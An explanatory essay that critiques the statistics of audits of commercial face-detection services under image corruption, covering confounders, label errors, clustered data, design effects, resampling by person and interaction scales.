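With only four datasets, the gender gap could be an accident of which ones the researchers used. As a rough check, we can treat the odds ratios from the audit's four main regressions as four observations and calculate a 95% confidence interval for their average on the log scale. For men relative to women, the interval runs from 0.93 to 1.26. It includes 1, even though the t-values in the four regressions are between 16 and 35 in absolute value. For older relative to middle-aged people, the interval runs from 1.02 to 1.74, so it only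 just excludes 1. In their 2022 follow-up, Dooley and colleagues found the smallest gender gaps on UTKFace, and for this reason they recommend that future audits use more datasets.

### What else is in the picture

Suppose a service misclassifies 5% of close-up pictures and 20% of distant ones, whatever the person's age. If 80% of the younger people's pictures are close-ups but only 60% of the older people's are, the error rates are 8% and 11%. The three-point gap comes entirely from distance. Distance is a confounder here, a factor that differs between the groups and also affects the outcome. Pose, a hand in front of the face and the sharpness of the original photograph can also be confounders. Corruption can make the problem worse, because a blur ten pixels wide barely changes a face 400 pixels across but can erase one 40 pixels across.

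Pictures vary most in MIAP, which has whole scenes instead of cropped faces. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (Schumann, Ricco and colleagues, 2021) reports that annotators drew 454,331 boxes around people in 100,000 images, or about 4.5 per image, and labelled each person's age and gender. The audit, however, gives each image a single error score, based on the number of faces in the whole scene.

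The audit's published group sizes add up to 8,194, the number of MIAP images, so each image has only one age label and one gender label. Some images contain several people, and neither the papers nor the public code shows how the researchers chose the labels for those images.

MIAP has boxes for 9,023 people whom annotators judged to look older, but the audit had only 981 images in its older groups. None of those groups reached the cap of 1,500 images, so something other than the cap must have excluded most of these people. Perhaps the researchers kept only images that showed a single person, or used only part of the dataset.

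If they did include group pictures, the error rates depend on how many faces are in each picture. Suppose a service has an independent 5% chance of losing each face when a picture is corrupted. The face count then changes in 5% of pictures with one face and 23% of those with five. The error rates in MIAP are 13.7% for women and 15.4% for men. At a 5% chance per face, averages of about 2.9 faces in the women's pictures and 3.3 in the men's would produce that whole gap. The lost face may not belong to the person whose label the image carries.

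Dooley and colleagues suggest that MIAP's unusually large age gaps may come from its natural scenes, which sometimes contain several faces. But having several faces in a picture can't explain the age gaps in Adience and UTKFace, where each picture shows one main face.

### Labels that depend on the picture

Casual Conversations is the only one of the audit's four datasets in which participants gave their own age and gender. In the other three, the labels record only how old a person looks and which gender the person appears to be. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021), which introduced Casual Conversations, presents its self-provided labels as unique, and *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) calls it one of the few public datasets with such labels.

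Random mistakes in the group labels make a gap look smaller. If two equally large groups have error rates of 9% and 12%, and annotators put 10% of each group into the other, the measured rates are 9.3% and 11.7%, and the measured gap is 2.4 points instead of 3. If all label mistakes were like this, the audits would understate the gaps.

Labelling mistakes that depend on the picture can create the appearance of a gap where none exists, and MIAP's instructions could have caused such mistakes. Schumann and colleagues told annotators who were unsure between two age groups to choose the older one. If age is harder to judge in unclear pictures, some unclear pictures of middle-aged people will have ended up in the older group.

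Annotators would not have to mislabel many pictures to produce this gap. Suppose a service has an error rate of 12% on clear pictures of either age group and 40% on unclear ones. If 18% of the pictures labelled "older" are unclear pictures of middle-aged people, and the rest are clear, the older group's error rate is 17%. The odds ratio relative to clear pictures of middle-aged people is then 1.51, the same as in the audit's main MIAP results. Middle-aged people outnumber older ones by 26 to 1 in MIAP, so mislabelling fewer than 1% of them as older would be enough.

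These error rates are invented. The labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because with the same MIAP images and labels, the odds ratio for older relative to middle-aged people was 2.60 for Amazon's service and 0.99 for Google's. Mislabelling could produce such different results only if Google's service performed much better on unclear pictures.

In a January 2022 paper, Dooley and colleagues describe the exact ages in UTKFace as probably wrong, because it is nearly impossible to tell a person's exact age from a photograph. They sort the ages into broad bands instead. The doubtful ages are another reason to distrust the 2021 regression that estimates the effect of each additional year of age in that dataset.

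The leftover categories are the hardest to interpret. Annotators in MIAP were supposed to choose "unknown" when an image had too little information, and they did so for about 40% of people when labeling gender and about 40% when labeling age. The label therefore reflects the picture more than the person, which fits the audit's suggestion that many of these faces are small or hidden.

Nearly everyone in the "Other" category of Casual Conversations gave no answer about their gender. The two people who did choose "other" had an error rate of 4.9%, compared with 8.8% for the whole category. Neither figure is good evidence about people who are neither men nor women, because one comes from two people and the other mostly from people whose gender is unrecorded.

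### When the clean result is already wrong

Because the Maryland audits treat a service's clean result as correct, they can miss a large gap in the faces it fails to find. In this invented example, each photograph shows one person:

| | Younger people | Older people |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 100 | 100 |
| Faces found in clean images | 98 | 80 |
| Faces still found after adding fog | 90 | 72 |
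| Relative corruption error | 8% | 8% |
| Faces missed in fog | 10% | 28% |

The relative corruption error shows no gap, although the service misses nearly three times as many older people in the fog. This metric correctly measures how often fog changed the result, but someone choosing a service would care more about how many people it misses in fog.

A measure like this can even make the worse-served group look more robust. A service usually fails first on the most difficult pictures, and a face it already missed in the clean image can't count as a new miss after corruption. If one group has many such pictures, the service finds fewer of its faces in the clean images, so corruption can cause fewer new misses.

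Something like this may have happened in MIAP. In the audit's main regression, people of unknown age have the lowest odds of error of any age group, at 0.78 times those of the youngest group. Yet Amazon's high gender error rate on clean images of women of unknown age suggests that its service often found no face. Annotators could record a gender for someone whose face was not visible, so some of these pictures may show no face. This evidence is only suggestive, because the audit's text gives a high error rate of 19.9% for a set of images that mostly belong to the same category.

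How much the problem matters depends on how often services fail on clean images. Dooley and colleagues describe clean errors as far below 1%, but their measure defines clean error as zero, however many faces a service misses. In the Two-Face audit, Microsoft's service missed 18% of the faces in clean FairFace photographs. Misses are probably rarer in tightly cropped portraits than in MIAP's scenes.

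The hand-drawn boxes on 772 images do not resolve this, because the researchers used them only to calculate precision, which does not count missed faces. If a service finds four of the five faces in a picture and boxes all four correctly, its precision is 100%. A better check would be recall, the share of real faces the service finds, reported separately for each group on the clean images.

### Whether some groups have worse photographs

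If one group's photographs were already worse, corruption would push more of them past the point where a service fails. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (Kabbani, Raja and colleagues, 2025) compares photograph quality across groups using ISO/IEC 29794-5, an international standard for judging face images. The standard's measures include an overall quality score and separate scores for features such as brightness and even lighting. The researchers applied all of them to about 32,000 images of some 5,900 people from four datasets.

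In this study, no measure differed clearly by age or gender, but two differed by skin tone. Photographs of darker-skinned people tended to have lower scores for average brightness and for dynamic range, the spread between the dark and light parts of the image. Photograph quality therefore varied with skin tone, but the study gives no support to the idea that poor photographs explain the age and gender gaps.

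The study by Kabbani and colleagues doesn't rule the idea out either. They compared the groups by looking at plots of the scores and report no effect sizes or significance tests, so they could easily have missed a small difference in quality, of the kind that might produce a one-point gap in errors. They also discarded images in which their software found no face, and these probably included some of the poorest in quality.

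The age comparison is weaker than the gender comparison. Only two of the datasets contained people aged 60 to 80, and neither came with recorded ages, so the researchers used a classifier to estimate them. If it mistook some older people for younger ones and vice versa, any real difference in photo quality would look smaller. The Maryland audit used none of the four datasets, so the older people in Adience or MIAP could still have worse photographs than the younger ones.

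### Hair, pose and better annotation

The most direct way to investigate these explanations is to record far more about each picture. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduced FHIBE, a dataset that does this. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and areas. All participants consented to this use and reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry. The annotations also cover pose, hairstyle, lighting, distance from the camera and the position of 33 points on the face and body.

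The researchers tested two public face detectors, RetinaFace and MTCNN, on these photographs without adding any corruption. Both were more accurate for people who use "she" than for people who use "he", which is the same direction as most of the gender gaps in the Maryland audits. To find out why, Xiang and colleagues predicted a detector's score on each image from the annotations:

1. They fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the images by some feature, such as whether hair is visible.
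2. They ranked the features by how much they improved the predictions and kept the most important ones, usually six.
3. They fitted a single decision tree to see whether each feature raised or lowered the score.
4. They repeated the comparison on 5,000 random resamples of the data to estimate its standard errors.

For RetinaFace, a lack of visible hair was a significant cause of the gender gap. People without visible hair who use "he" were often bald, which made their faces harder to detect, while those who use "she" were usually wearing close-fitting headwear that left the outline of the face clear.

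This gives some support to Dooley and colleagues' suggestion that hair explains the gap against men, but it points to the difficulty of detecting bald men rather than the size of women's heads. Nobody has tested either explanation on the commercial services with corrupted photographs.

FHIBE also shows a gap that may come from the pictures. Faster R-CNN, a program that detects whole people instead of faces, performed differently across skin tones. Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference when they looked only at images in which many of the 33 points were visible, and concluded that most of the gap came from people whose bodies were partly hidden. This is plausible, but any gap is also harder to detect in a smaller set of images, so an equivalence test would have been more convincing.

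A random forest finds features that are associated with errors, and some of them may be proxies for others that nobody recorded. The FHIBE photographs are also better than many that a real service receives. They had to come from cameras with at least eight megapixels and be clear enough for annotators to mark facial features. Even so, the analysis is much more informative than a regression with only age, gender, corruption and provider.

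### When to adjust for the picture

A strong objection to this view is that an error harms the person it affects, whatever caused it. A man who fails an age check gains nothing from learning that his pose or the lighting was to blame. If older people take photographs in worse light, a service that fails in bad light will fail them more often, and an auditor who adjusted for lighting would hide this from the service's customers.

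Whether to adjust for a factor depends on whether it would also differ between the groups in actual use. If the difference exists only because of how the data were collected or labelled, the auditor should remove it. Lighting in Casual Conversations is a good example, because the audit's own sampling helped to create the imbalance. The researchers capped the number of frames at 1,500 for each lighting condition in each group. Darker-skinned women aged 19 to 45 reached the cap in both conditions, which is the only reason their split is even. Darker-skinned women aged 65 and over were too few to reach it, and the researchers took 547 bright frames and 100 dim ones. Those numbers are not evidence that older users would have better lighting. Adjusting for lighting makes the age gap larger here, so adjustment does not always support the sceptic's view.

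Adjusting for features of the people themselves, rather than of the photographs, can hide a real gap. Baldness is more common in men, so a detector that fails on bald heads will fail on more men. Comparing only men and women with visible hair would help an engineer find the cause, but it would not show that the detector works equally well for both. Xiang and colleagues found that face-parsing programs, which divide a face into parts such as the eyes and nose, did worse on older people, largely because of grey or white facial hair. An auditor who adjusted for grey beards would remove much of what distinguishes an older man's face from a younger one's. Adjusting for the brightness of the face could similarly remove part of the effect of skin tone.

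Distance, pose and camera quality can cause a gap in one setting and not in another. In the earlier example, where the error rates were 8% and 11% because older people were further from the camera, the gap would disappear at an entrance gate that photographs everyone from the same distance. It would remain in a phone app if older customers held their phones further away. In that case, an audit should report the gap both with and without adjustment for distance. The unadjusted gap shows how many more older customers will have trouble, and the adjusted gap shows whether better instructions for taking the photograph would solve the problem.

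The argument from harm justifies using unadjusted gaps only when the photographs resemble those that people submit, and the audit's datasets were not built to match those. MIAP's images come from Flickr, and Schumann and colleagues warn that they may not represent how the programs tested on them are used. The cap of 1,500 images per group changed the mix of images further. An unadjusted gap measured on these images may therefore be quite different from the gap that a service's users experience.

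## How many independent observations the data contain

The 2021 audit by Dooley and colleagues has 3.4 million rows for Adience, but they come from only 14,919 photographs. With 76 versions of each photograph and three providers, there should be 228 rows for each and 3,401,532 in all. The published table has 97 fewer because some of Microsoft's results are missing.

Those 228 rows are not independent evidence about men or women. If an awkward angle makes a face hard to find in fog, the same face will probably be hard to find in snow, and hard for Google's service as well as Amazon's. The published standard errors do not account for this clustering, so they are too small for comparisons between groups of people, and the t-values are too large.

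Photographs of the same person also tend to be alike. Casual Conversations has about 15 videos for each of its 3,011 participants. The audit took one frame from each of 21,444 videos, an average of at least seven per participant. The audit's 4.9 million rows for this dataset therefore come from at most 3,011 people, with about 1,620 rows per person.

### What repeated versions add

Suppose any two rows from the same photograph have a correlation of ρ (rho), and the variance of a single row is σ². The variance of the photograph's average over *m* rows is then

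variance = σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] / *m*

As *m* grows, this variance falls towards ρσ², not zero. With ρ = 0.3, 15 rows reduce it to 0.35σ², and 228 rows reduce it only to 0.30σ². A person's gender is the same in every version of a photograph, so the extra versions add little information about the gap between men and women. If the audit had used one provider and 15 versions of each photograph, it would have made a fifteenth as many requests, and the standard error of its gender gap would have been only about 7% larger.

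Comparisons between corruptions use the same photographs, since each one appears in both foggy and snowy versions. Subtracting one result from the other removes whatever makes that face difficult in general. If the correlation ρ between the two results is 0.3, the standard error of the difference is 16% smaller than it would be with separate photographs. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) gives the general formula for comparing two classifiers on the same data, in which the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance.

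Pairing can also make the published standard errors too small, because rows from the same provider are probably more alike than rows from different providers. If the correlations were 0.4 within a provider and 0.3 between providers, the correct standard error for Microsoft relative to Amazon on Adience would be nearly three times the published one. The t-value would go from −129 to about −45, which is still overwhelming evidence of a difference.

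### The design effect

The design effect, which comes from survey statistics, measures how much clustering inflates the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of rows in each cluster. Dividing the number of rows by the design effect gives the effective sample size, and dividing a t-value by the square root of the design effect gives a corrected t-value. Even small clusters can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to safety tests of AI systems and gives the example of clusters of 25 similar prompts with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is only 29% of the number of prompts.

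For men relative to women on Adience, the published odds ratio is 1.076 and the t-value is 24.6. The table shows how these results change with *m* = 228 and different values of ρ, which are assumed because the audit does not report the correlation.

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective number of rows | t-value | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,401,435 | 24.6 | 1.07 to 1.08 |
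| 0.1 | 23.7 | 143,500 | 5.1 | 1.05 to 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 69.1 | 49,200 | 3.0 | 1.03 to 1.13 |
| 0.6 | 137.2 | 24,800 | 2.1 | 1.005 to 1.15 |
| 1 | 228 | 14,900 | 1.6 | 0.99 to 1.17 |

The result stops being significant when ρ exceeds about 0.69. A correlation that high is unlikely, because noise causes far more errors than brightness changes do. Even if every photograph that failed under brightness also failed under noise, many others would fail only under noise. This limits the average correlation to about 0.6, according to a rough calculation from the published odds. The repeated versions alone probably don't account for the gender gap on Adience, but they make its size much less certain. With ρ = 0.3, the interval for the gap widens from about 1.0–1.2 percentage points to 0.4–1.9. That is still within a two-point margin, but the result would be inconclusive with a margin of one point or half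 a point.

The evidence for larger gaps is much stronger. In UTKFace, the gap between older and younger women is 3.6 points. If each photograph shows a different woman, the 95% interval runs from about 2.4 to 4.8 points when ρ, the correlation between versions of a photograph, is 0.3. It widens to 1.4 to 5.8 points when ρ is 1, which treats all the versions of a photograph as one observation. The interval therefore stays above one point whatever the correlation.

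For Casual Conversations, the calculation needs a second correlation, between rows from different photographs of the same person. With about seven photographs each, the design effect is roughly

1 + 227 × ρ(same photograph) + 1,396 × ρ(same person, different photograph)

The second correlation has a larger multiplier because far more of a person's rows come from their other photographs than from the same photograph. If the two correlations are 0.3 and 0.1, the t-value for men relative to women falls from 35.2 to 2.4. It drops below 1.96 when the second correlation reaches 0.18. The formula assumes that everyone supplied the same number of photographs. Unequal numbers reduce the number of independent observations further.

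Anyone with the row-level results and identifiers for the photographs and people could estimate both correlations. Dooley and colleagues say they have made the raw data from their follow-up study public.

### Fifteen photographs, perhaps of one person

The most extreme case is in the audit's regressions for Casual Conversations, where, among people aged 65 and over, those in the "Other" gender category have an odds ratio of 3.07 relative to women (t = 28). In two models with interaction terms, the corresponding odds ratios are 3.39 and 3.35 (t = 30 and 29). No other group of people in the face-detection tables has a ratio this large.

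According to the audit's counts, this group has 15 photographs, 12 in bright light and three in dim light, all of darker-skinned people. The regressions leave out the clean images but include 75 corrupted versions of each photograph, each tested on three services, so the 15 photographs produce 3,375 rows. The odds imply that the services made errors on about 26% of these rows, compared with 10% for women of the same age.

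All 15 photographs may show one person, because the "Other" category has 966 photographs of 64 people, an average of about 15 each.

That person probably did not choose "other" as a gender, either. Only two participants did, and their combined error rate was 4.9%. If one of them had an error rate of 26% and each supplied about 15 photographs, the combined rate would have been at least 13%. The apparently strong evidence about older people who are neither men nor women probably comes from one older person who left a question blank.

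If ρ is 0.3 within a photograph and the photographs show 15 different people, the t-value falls from 28 to 3.4. If all the photographs show one person, and different photographs of that person have a correlation of 0.1, the t-value falls to 1.4. The 0.1 has to be assumed, because one person's photographs can't show how much older people in this category differ from one another.

The larger group, the whole "Other" category, has a similar problem. With correlations of 0.3 and 0.1 and 15 photographs per person, its t-value in the main regression would fall from 14.4 to about 0.7.

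### Averages and cluster-robust standard errors

The simplest remedy is to average the errors for each person and analyse the averages. *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, recommends the same for repeated answers to one question, and uses the ecologist Hurlbert's term "sacrificial pseudoreplication" for treating repeated measurements as independent. Averaging works well for comparing men with women, but it discards the information needed to compare corruptions.

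Dooley and colleagues used rank tests in their 2022 follow-up. These tests also assume independent observations, so they need this step too. If the researchers ranked every corrupted version separately, their p-values are too small, even after Holm's correction.

Cluster-robust standard errors keep all the rows. For a single error rate *p*, the formula is

standard error = √[ Σ (*e*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ*p*)² ] / *N*

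where cluster *i* has *e*ᵢ errors in *m*ᵢ rows, and *N* is the total number of rows. The method works like this:

1. Calculate the error rate as usual.
2. For each cluster, subtract the number of errors expected at that rate from the number observed.
3. Square the differences and add them up.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of rows.

Suppose 100 photographs have 225 corrupted rows each, and a service fails on every row of ten photographs and on no rows of the other 90. The error rate is 10%. Treating the 22,500 rows as independent gives a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. The cluster-robust formula gives 3 points, the same as for 100 independent photographs. If the errors were spread at random across the photographs, the two formulas would roughly agree. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, describes the cluster-robust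 formula as a "sliding scale" between these two extremes.

In a regression, the software applies the same idea to the standard error of every coefficient and leaves the odds ratios unchanged. The clusters must be independent, but rows within a cluster can be related in any way. Hong and colleagues therefore advise clustering at the highest independent level, which for Casual Conversations is the person. Clustering by person also accounts for the similarity between versions of the same photograph.

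Hong and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 50 to 200 clusters of 100 to 300 rows. When every pair of rows in a cluster was equally alike, 95% intervals that ignored clustering often contained the true value 20% to 40% of the time. The cluster-robust intervals contained it about 92% to 95% of the time.

They also tested a classifier that recognises activities such as walking and sitting from the sensors in 25 people's phones. It scored 0.774, and they asked whether this was reliably above a benchmark of 0.755. Allowing for the clustering of readings by person raised the standard error from 0.004 to 0.020 and the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.181. With roughly 370 readings per person, a correlation of only about 0.06 between results from the same person is enough to raise the standard error that much.

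Clustered standard errors become unreliable with few clusters. *GYROval* cites a guideline of about 50 clusters from the economists Cameron and Miller, and gives a false-positive rate of 8% to 12% instead of 5% with only 11 to 20. *Position* (2025), a paper on small language-model tests, also advises against them when data are scarce and favours a Bayesian model of the clusters.

The formula fails for a group of one person. The group's error rate is that person's error rate, so the observed and expected errors are equal and the standard error is zero. A regression that gives older people in the "Other" category their own term would have the same problem if all 15 photographs show one person. Each group in the comparison therefore needs enough people, and the total number of people in the dataset does not show whether it has them.

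### Modelling the correlation

Generalised estimating equations, which Liang and Zeger introduced in 1986, also use the correlation when fitting the model. The software fits the ordinary regression, estimates ρ from its residuals, and refits the model with weights that allow for that correlation. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle, then calculates cluster-robust standard errors. The odds ratios are usually still sound if the assumed pattern of correlation is wrong, as long as there are many clusters.

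This method would barely change the gender ratio on Adience, because every photograph has almost exactly the same number of rows. It could matter more on Casual Conversations, because someone with 15 photographs would no longer count five times as much as someone with three. It would also estimate the missing ρ. It needs about as many clusters as cluster-robust standard errors do, and fails for the same small groups.

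A mixed model instead gives each photograph and each person a difficulty of their own:

log[ *p* / (1 − *p*) ] = β₀ + β(age) + β(gender) + β(corruption) + β(provider) + *u*(photograph) + *v*(person)

The software assumes that the *u* and *v* values follow bell curves centred on zero and estimates the curves' widths, rather than estimating each value freely. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a model of this kind for chatbot tests, with a term for each prompt because the same prompts recur under different conditions. The face audit had too few datasets and services for a mixed model of what causes the gaps, but it has plenty of photographs to fit this model.

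Mixed models need more assumptions than the other methods. The model above assumes that the difficulty of photographs follows a bell curve, which may fit badly because some photographs may never cause an error at any severity. It also assumes that each photograph is equally difficult, on the log-odds scale, for every provider and corruption. If that is wrong, the standard errors for comparisons between providers will usually be too small, unless the analyst adds terms that let the difficulty vary.

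A mixed model also changes what the odds ratio means. The ratio then compares a man and a woman whose photographs are equally difficult, and it is further from 1 than the ratio for the whole population. If the difficulty of photographs had a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale, the current odds ratio of 1.076 would become about 1.12. Someone who compared the two figures could mistake the change of method for a wider gap.

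For very small groups, a related approach pulls each measured result towards the average. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) gives the formula

estimate = average + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (measured result − average)

where τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true results and σ is the standard error of this group's result. Suppose that true error rates vary around 10% with a standard deviation of three points, and take the older "Other" group's rate of 26%. If its 3,375 rows were independent, the standard error would be 0.75 points and the estimate would hardly move, at about 25%. With one person and correlations of 0.3 and 0.1, the standard error is nearly 15 points and the estimate is about 10.6%. The formula treats σ as known, so it protects against flukes only if the standard error already allows for clustering.

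### Resampling whole people

Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by repeating the analysis on resampled data. Here it needs to resample people instead of rows:

1. Draw people at random from the dataset, with replacement, until the sample has as many people as the original. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Include every photograph, version and provider for each person drawn.
3. Recalculate the gap.
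4. Repeat about 2,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

*Faces or Models?* (Wang, 2026) used this method to test five programs that recognise facial expressions, using 12 photographs of each of 171 people. One program was 13.7 percentage points less accurate for people aged 69 to 80 than for people aged 19 to 31 (interval 9.5 to 18.1). A large age gap can therefore be clear with fewer than 60 people in each age group.

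That interval is only about 16% wider than one that treats the photographs as independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.03 between photographs of the same person. If that correlation were the same for face detection in Casual Conversations, and ρ within a photograph were 0.3, the t-value for men relative to women would be about 3.3. This gives some reason to expect the gender gap to remain statistically significant. But the correlation may differ in Casual Conversations, because Wang's photographs are studio portraits in identical lighting, each person posed six different expressions, and the task was not face detection.

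One part of the study repeatedly divided the same people into training and test groups. To compare tests for this part, Wang also simulated data with no true effect. A Wilcoxon test that treated the 20 divisions as independent gave a false positive in 25% of the simulated datasets, compared with 3% for a test on each person's average.

Researchers who test face recognition have started to resample people too. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) resamples identities instead of comparisons between photographs, and recalculates the recognition threshold each time. But *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets* (2025) notes that the field rarely treats reporting uncertainty as mandatory. Packages such as *evalci* (2026) can already resample whole clusters, so a lack of software is not the obstacle.

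If the result is an average over several corruptions, each resample should repeat the entire calculation, including the averaging. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) does this when comparing people's and classifiers' mistakes on corrupted images, though it resamples individual trials.

*Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) compared several methods on samples of 50 people from MORPH, a collection of mugshots. At error rates of 0.1% or less, the bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely. At higher error rates, the intervals that ignored clustering were too narrow. The second problem is more relevant here because average error rates under corruption are 7% or more. According to the paper, even photographs of different people may not be independent if they were taken on the same day with the same camera or lighting.

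Small groups are also a problem for the bootstrap. In *How Private is Private?* (2026), a study of methods for disguising faces, the widest intervals come from a dataset with only ten people. If a group had only one person, about 37% of resamples would leave the group out, and the rest would contain the same person with the same error rate. The bootstrap, like the cluster-robust formula, would therefore show no variation within the group.

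### Providers and corruptions that nobody tested

How an auditor should group rows into clusters depends partly on what they want to claim. In *New Report*, a summary of its 2026 guidance, the US standards agency NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The estimate for the wider population is less certain because another sample of questions would give a different result.

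The audit measured how three services handled these 14,919 photographs in May 2021, so describing those results hardly requires a significance test. To draw conclusions about men and women in general, we must treat the people photographed as a sample and allow for differences between them. Generalizing to all commercial face detection also means treating the providers as a sample of only three.

A rough check is to treat the three providers' odds ratios as three observations. For older people relative to the youngest group on MIAP, the 95% confidence interval for the average ratio is 0.76 to 2.48, even though the regression that combines all three providers gives a t-value of 57. For people over 60 relative to infants on Adience, the interval is 1.23 to 1.45. Neither interval deserves much weight, because three large companies are not a random sample of providers, but the Adience gap is clearly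 more consistent across the three.

The fifteen corruptions are the complete set if the goal is an average over this benchmark, but a small sample if the goal is to learn about bad photographs in general. Every photograph goes through every corruption, so clustering by person doesn't cover this second source of uncertainty. Two-way clustered standard errors, by person and by corruption, allow for both. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) used two-way clustering in a language-model audit that paired up to 2,700 invented biographies with up to 116 survey questions each. The large effects of political ideology remained statistically significant, but several small effects of race and age did not. In the face audits, the method would have only 15 corruption clusters, too few for its standard errors to be reliable.

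## Whether corruption widens a gap or repeats one already there

Even a precisely measured gap on corrupted images does not show that corruption caused it. If a service mislabels 12% of women and 20% of men in fog, it may have mislabelled more men in clear photographs too. Auditors therefore need to measure the gap on both clean and corrupted images. The difference between these two gaps is the robustness gap. Under corruption, the gap between groups can widen in percentage points but narrow in odds, or the reverse.

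### Wider in points, narrower in odds

In this invented example, corruption raises everyone's error rate, and men's was higher to begin with:

| | Women | Men | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 1% | 2% | 1 | 2.02 |
| Corrupted images | 12% | 20% | 8 | 1.83 |

Corruption adds 18 points to the men's error rate and 11 to the women's, so the gap grows by 7 points. But it multiplies the men's odds of an error by 12.25 and the women's by 13.5, so the men-to-women odds ratio falls.

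Statisticians call this kind of change an interaction. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, a paper on trials that test two treatments at once, defines it on both scales. Applied to this example, the definitions give

difference in gaps = 20 − 12 − 2 + 1 = 7 points

ratio of odds ratios = 1.83 / 2.02 = 0.91

Zero means no interaction on the first scale, and 1 means none on the second.

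Both results are correct. The first measures harm. Corruption causes 180 extra errors per 1,000 men and 110 per 1,000 women. The second shows whether corruption multiplies the odds of an error by the same factor in each group. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on how developmental disorders emerge in children, describes general agreement that absolute differences suit public health, but uses a multiplicative model for its own theory of how risks combine. The epidemiology guidelines *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* warn that neither scale points to a particular biological mechanism. A constant odds ratio would likewise be poor evidence that fog affects men's and women's faces in the same way. An audit concerned with harm to people should use the difference in percentage points as its main result.

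Real data can show the same conflict. *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (Shannin and Brumback, 2021) compares death rates among people with COVID-19 in Italy and Mexico in June 2020. For people in their forties, the rates were 0.9% in Italy and 7.5% in Mexico, and for people in their sixties, they were 10.6% and 25.3%. The odds ratio between the countries was larger for the younger group (8.9, compared with 2.9), but the gap in percentage points was larger for the older group (14.7, compared with 6.6).

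In simulations with random rates below 10%, the odds ratio and the difference in rates disagreed about 8% of the time. Disagreement is probably much more common in corruption audits, because corruption raises both groups' error rates from a low starting point, which tends to widen the gap in percentage points even if the odds ratio falls somewhat.

Shannin and Brumback also prove that if the ratio of error rates and the ratio of success rates both show a gap widening, or both show it narrowing, the odds ratio and the difference in points will agree with them. In the example, the two ratios conflict. The men's error rate goes from 2 times the women's to 1.67 times, which looks like a narrowing, but their success rate goes from 99% of the women's to 91%, which looks like a widening. When the ratios conflict, readers need all four error rates, and Shannin and Brumback recommend reporting such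 rates whenever possible.

The problem disappears if the clean gap is zero, because any gap on corrupted images is then a widening on every scale.

### Interaction terms in a logistic regression

A regression can test for a change in the odds ratio with an interaction term, also called a product term, just as it can test for differences between providers:

log[ *p* / (1 − *p*) ] = β₀ + β(man) + β(corrupted) + β(man × corrupted)

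The last coefficient is the logarithm of the ratio of the two odds ratios. In the example it is log(0.91), or about −0.10. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains that this coefficient measures interaction on the odds-ratio scale, and that the probabilities can still show an interaction when the coefficient is zero.

The reason is the S-shaped curve that turns log-odds into probabilities. The same step in log-odds changes the probability most near 50% and very little near 0% or 100%. If the odds ratio in the example had stayed at 2.02, the men's error rate on corrupted images would have been 21.6% and the gap 9.6 points. The curve alone would have widened the gap by 8.6 points, and the negative product term reduces that increase by 1.6 points.

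Karaca-Mandic, Norton and Dowd (2012), in *Interaction Terms in Nonlinear Models*, use a fictitious teaching dataset of 3,000 people to show how misleading the coefficient can be. The product term for age and being female is negative and far from significant (*z* = −0.80). Yet an extra year of age raises the probability of an outcome by an average of 1.38 percentage points for women and 0.97 for men, a difference that is generally significant. Karaca-Mandic and colleagues recommend calculating the effects on the probability itself.

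*Compression and Conditional Effects* (2015) argues against leaving out the product term and relying on the curve alone, even when the analyst cares about percentage points, because a model without the term can be heavily biased towards finding an interaction that does not exist.

### What the audit's models leave out

The gender regressions in the 2021 audit by Dooley and colleagues have no such term. Only one row in 76 is clean, so their odds ratio for men relative to women measures almost entirely the gap on corrupted images. In the invented example, pooling the data in the same proportions gives an odds ratio of 1.83, the same as for corrupted images alone.

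Such a model can also make a constant gap look like a growing one. In the example that introduced the robustness gap, error rates rose from 5% to 15% for younger people and from 10% to 20% for older people, so the gap stayed at five points. With equal numbers in each group and 75 corrupted versions of each clean image, the pooled odds ratio is 1.42. The model has to match the total number of clean errors, but not the number in each group. It therefore estimates clean error rates of 6.3% for younger people and 8.7% for older people, and the gap appears to roughly double, from 2.4 points to five.

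The earlier estimates of clean gender error rates have the same weakness. The 11% for girls and 26% for boys in UTKFace, for example, depend on the assumption that the odds ratio is the same with and without corruption.

The total number of errors on clean images still limits how large the clean gap can be. On Adience, about 0.6% of clean photographs have a gender error. Even if all of those photographs showed men or boys, the clean gap would be little more than one percentage point. The average gap on corrupted images is about nine points, based on a rough calculation from the published odds. If the audit scored these predictions against the dataset's labels, which is doubtful, corruption clearly widened the gap in points.

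The same argument does not work for the other datasets. On Casual Conversations, the gap on corrupted images is only about 1.4 points. The published error rate on clean images is 9.1%, and the regression implies about 4.8% for people who called themselves male or female. Either figure is high enough for the whole gap to have existed before corruption. Errors on clean images are also too common on UTKFace to rule out a gap that was already there.

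The face-detection results have a different limitation. The relative corruption error is always zero on clean images, so the gap on corrupted images equals the robustness gap. But that gap reflects how often the output changed, not how much accuracy fell.

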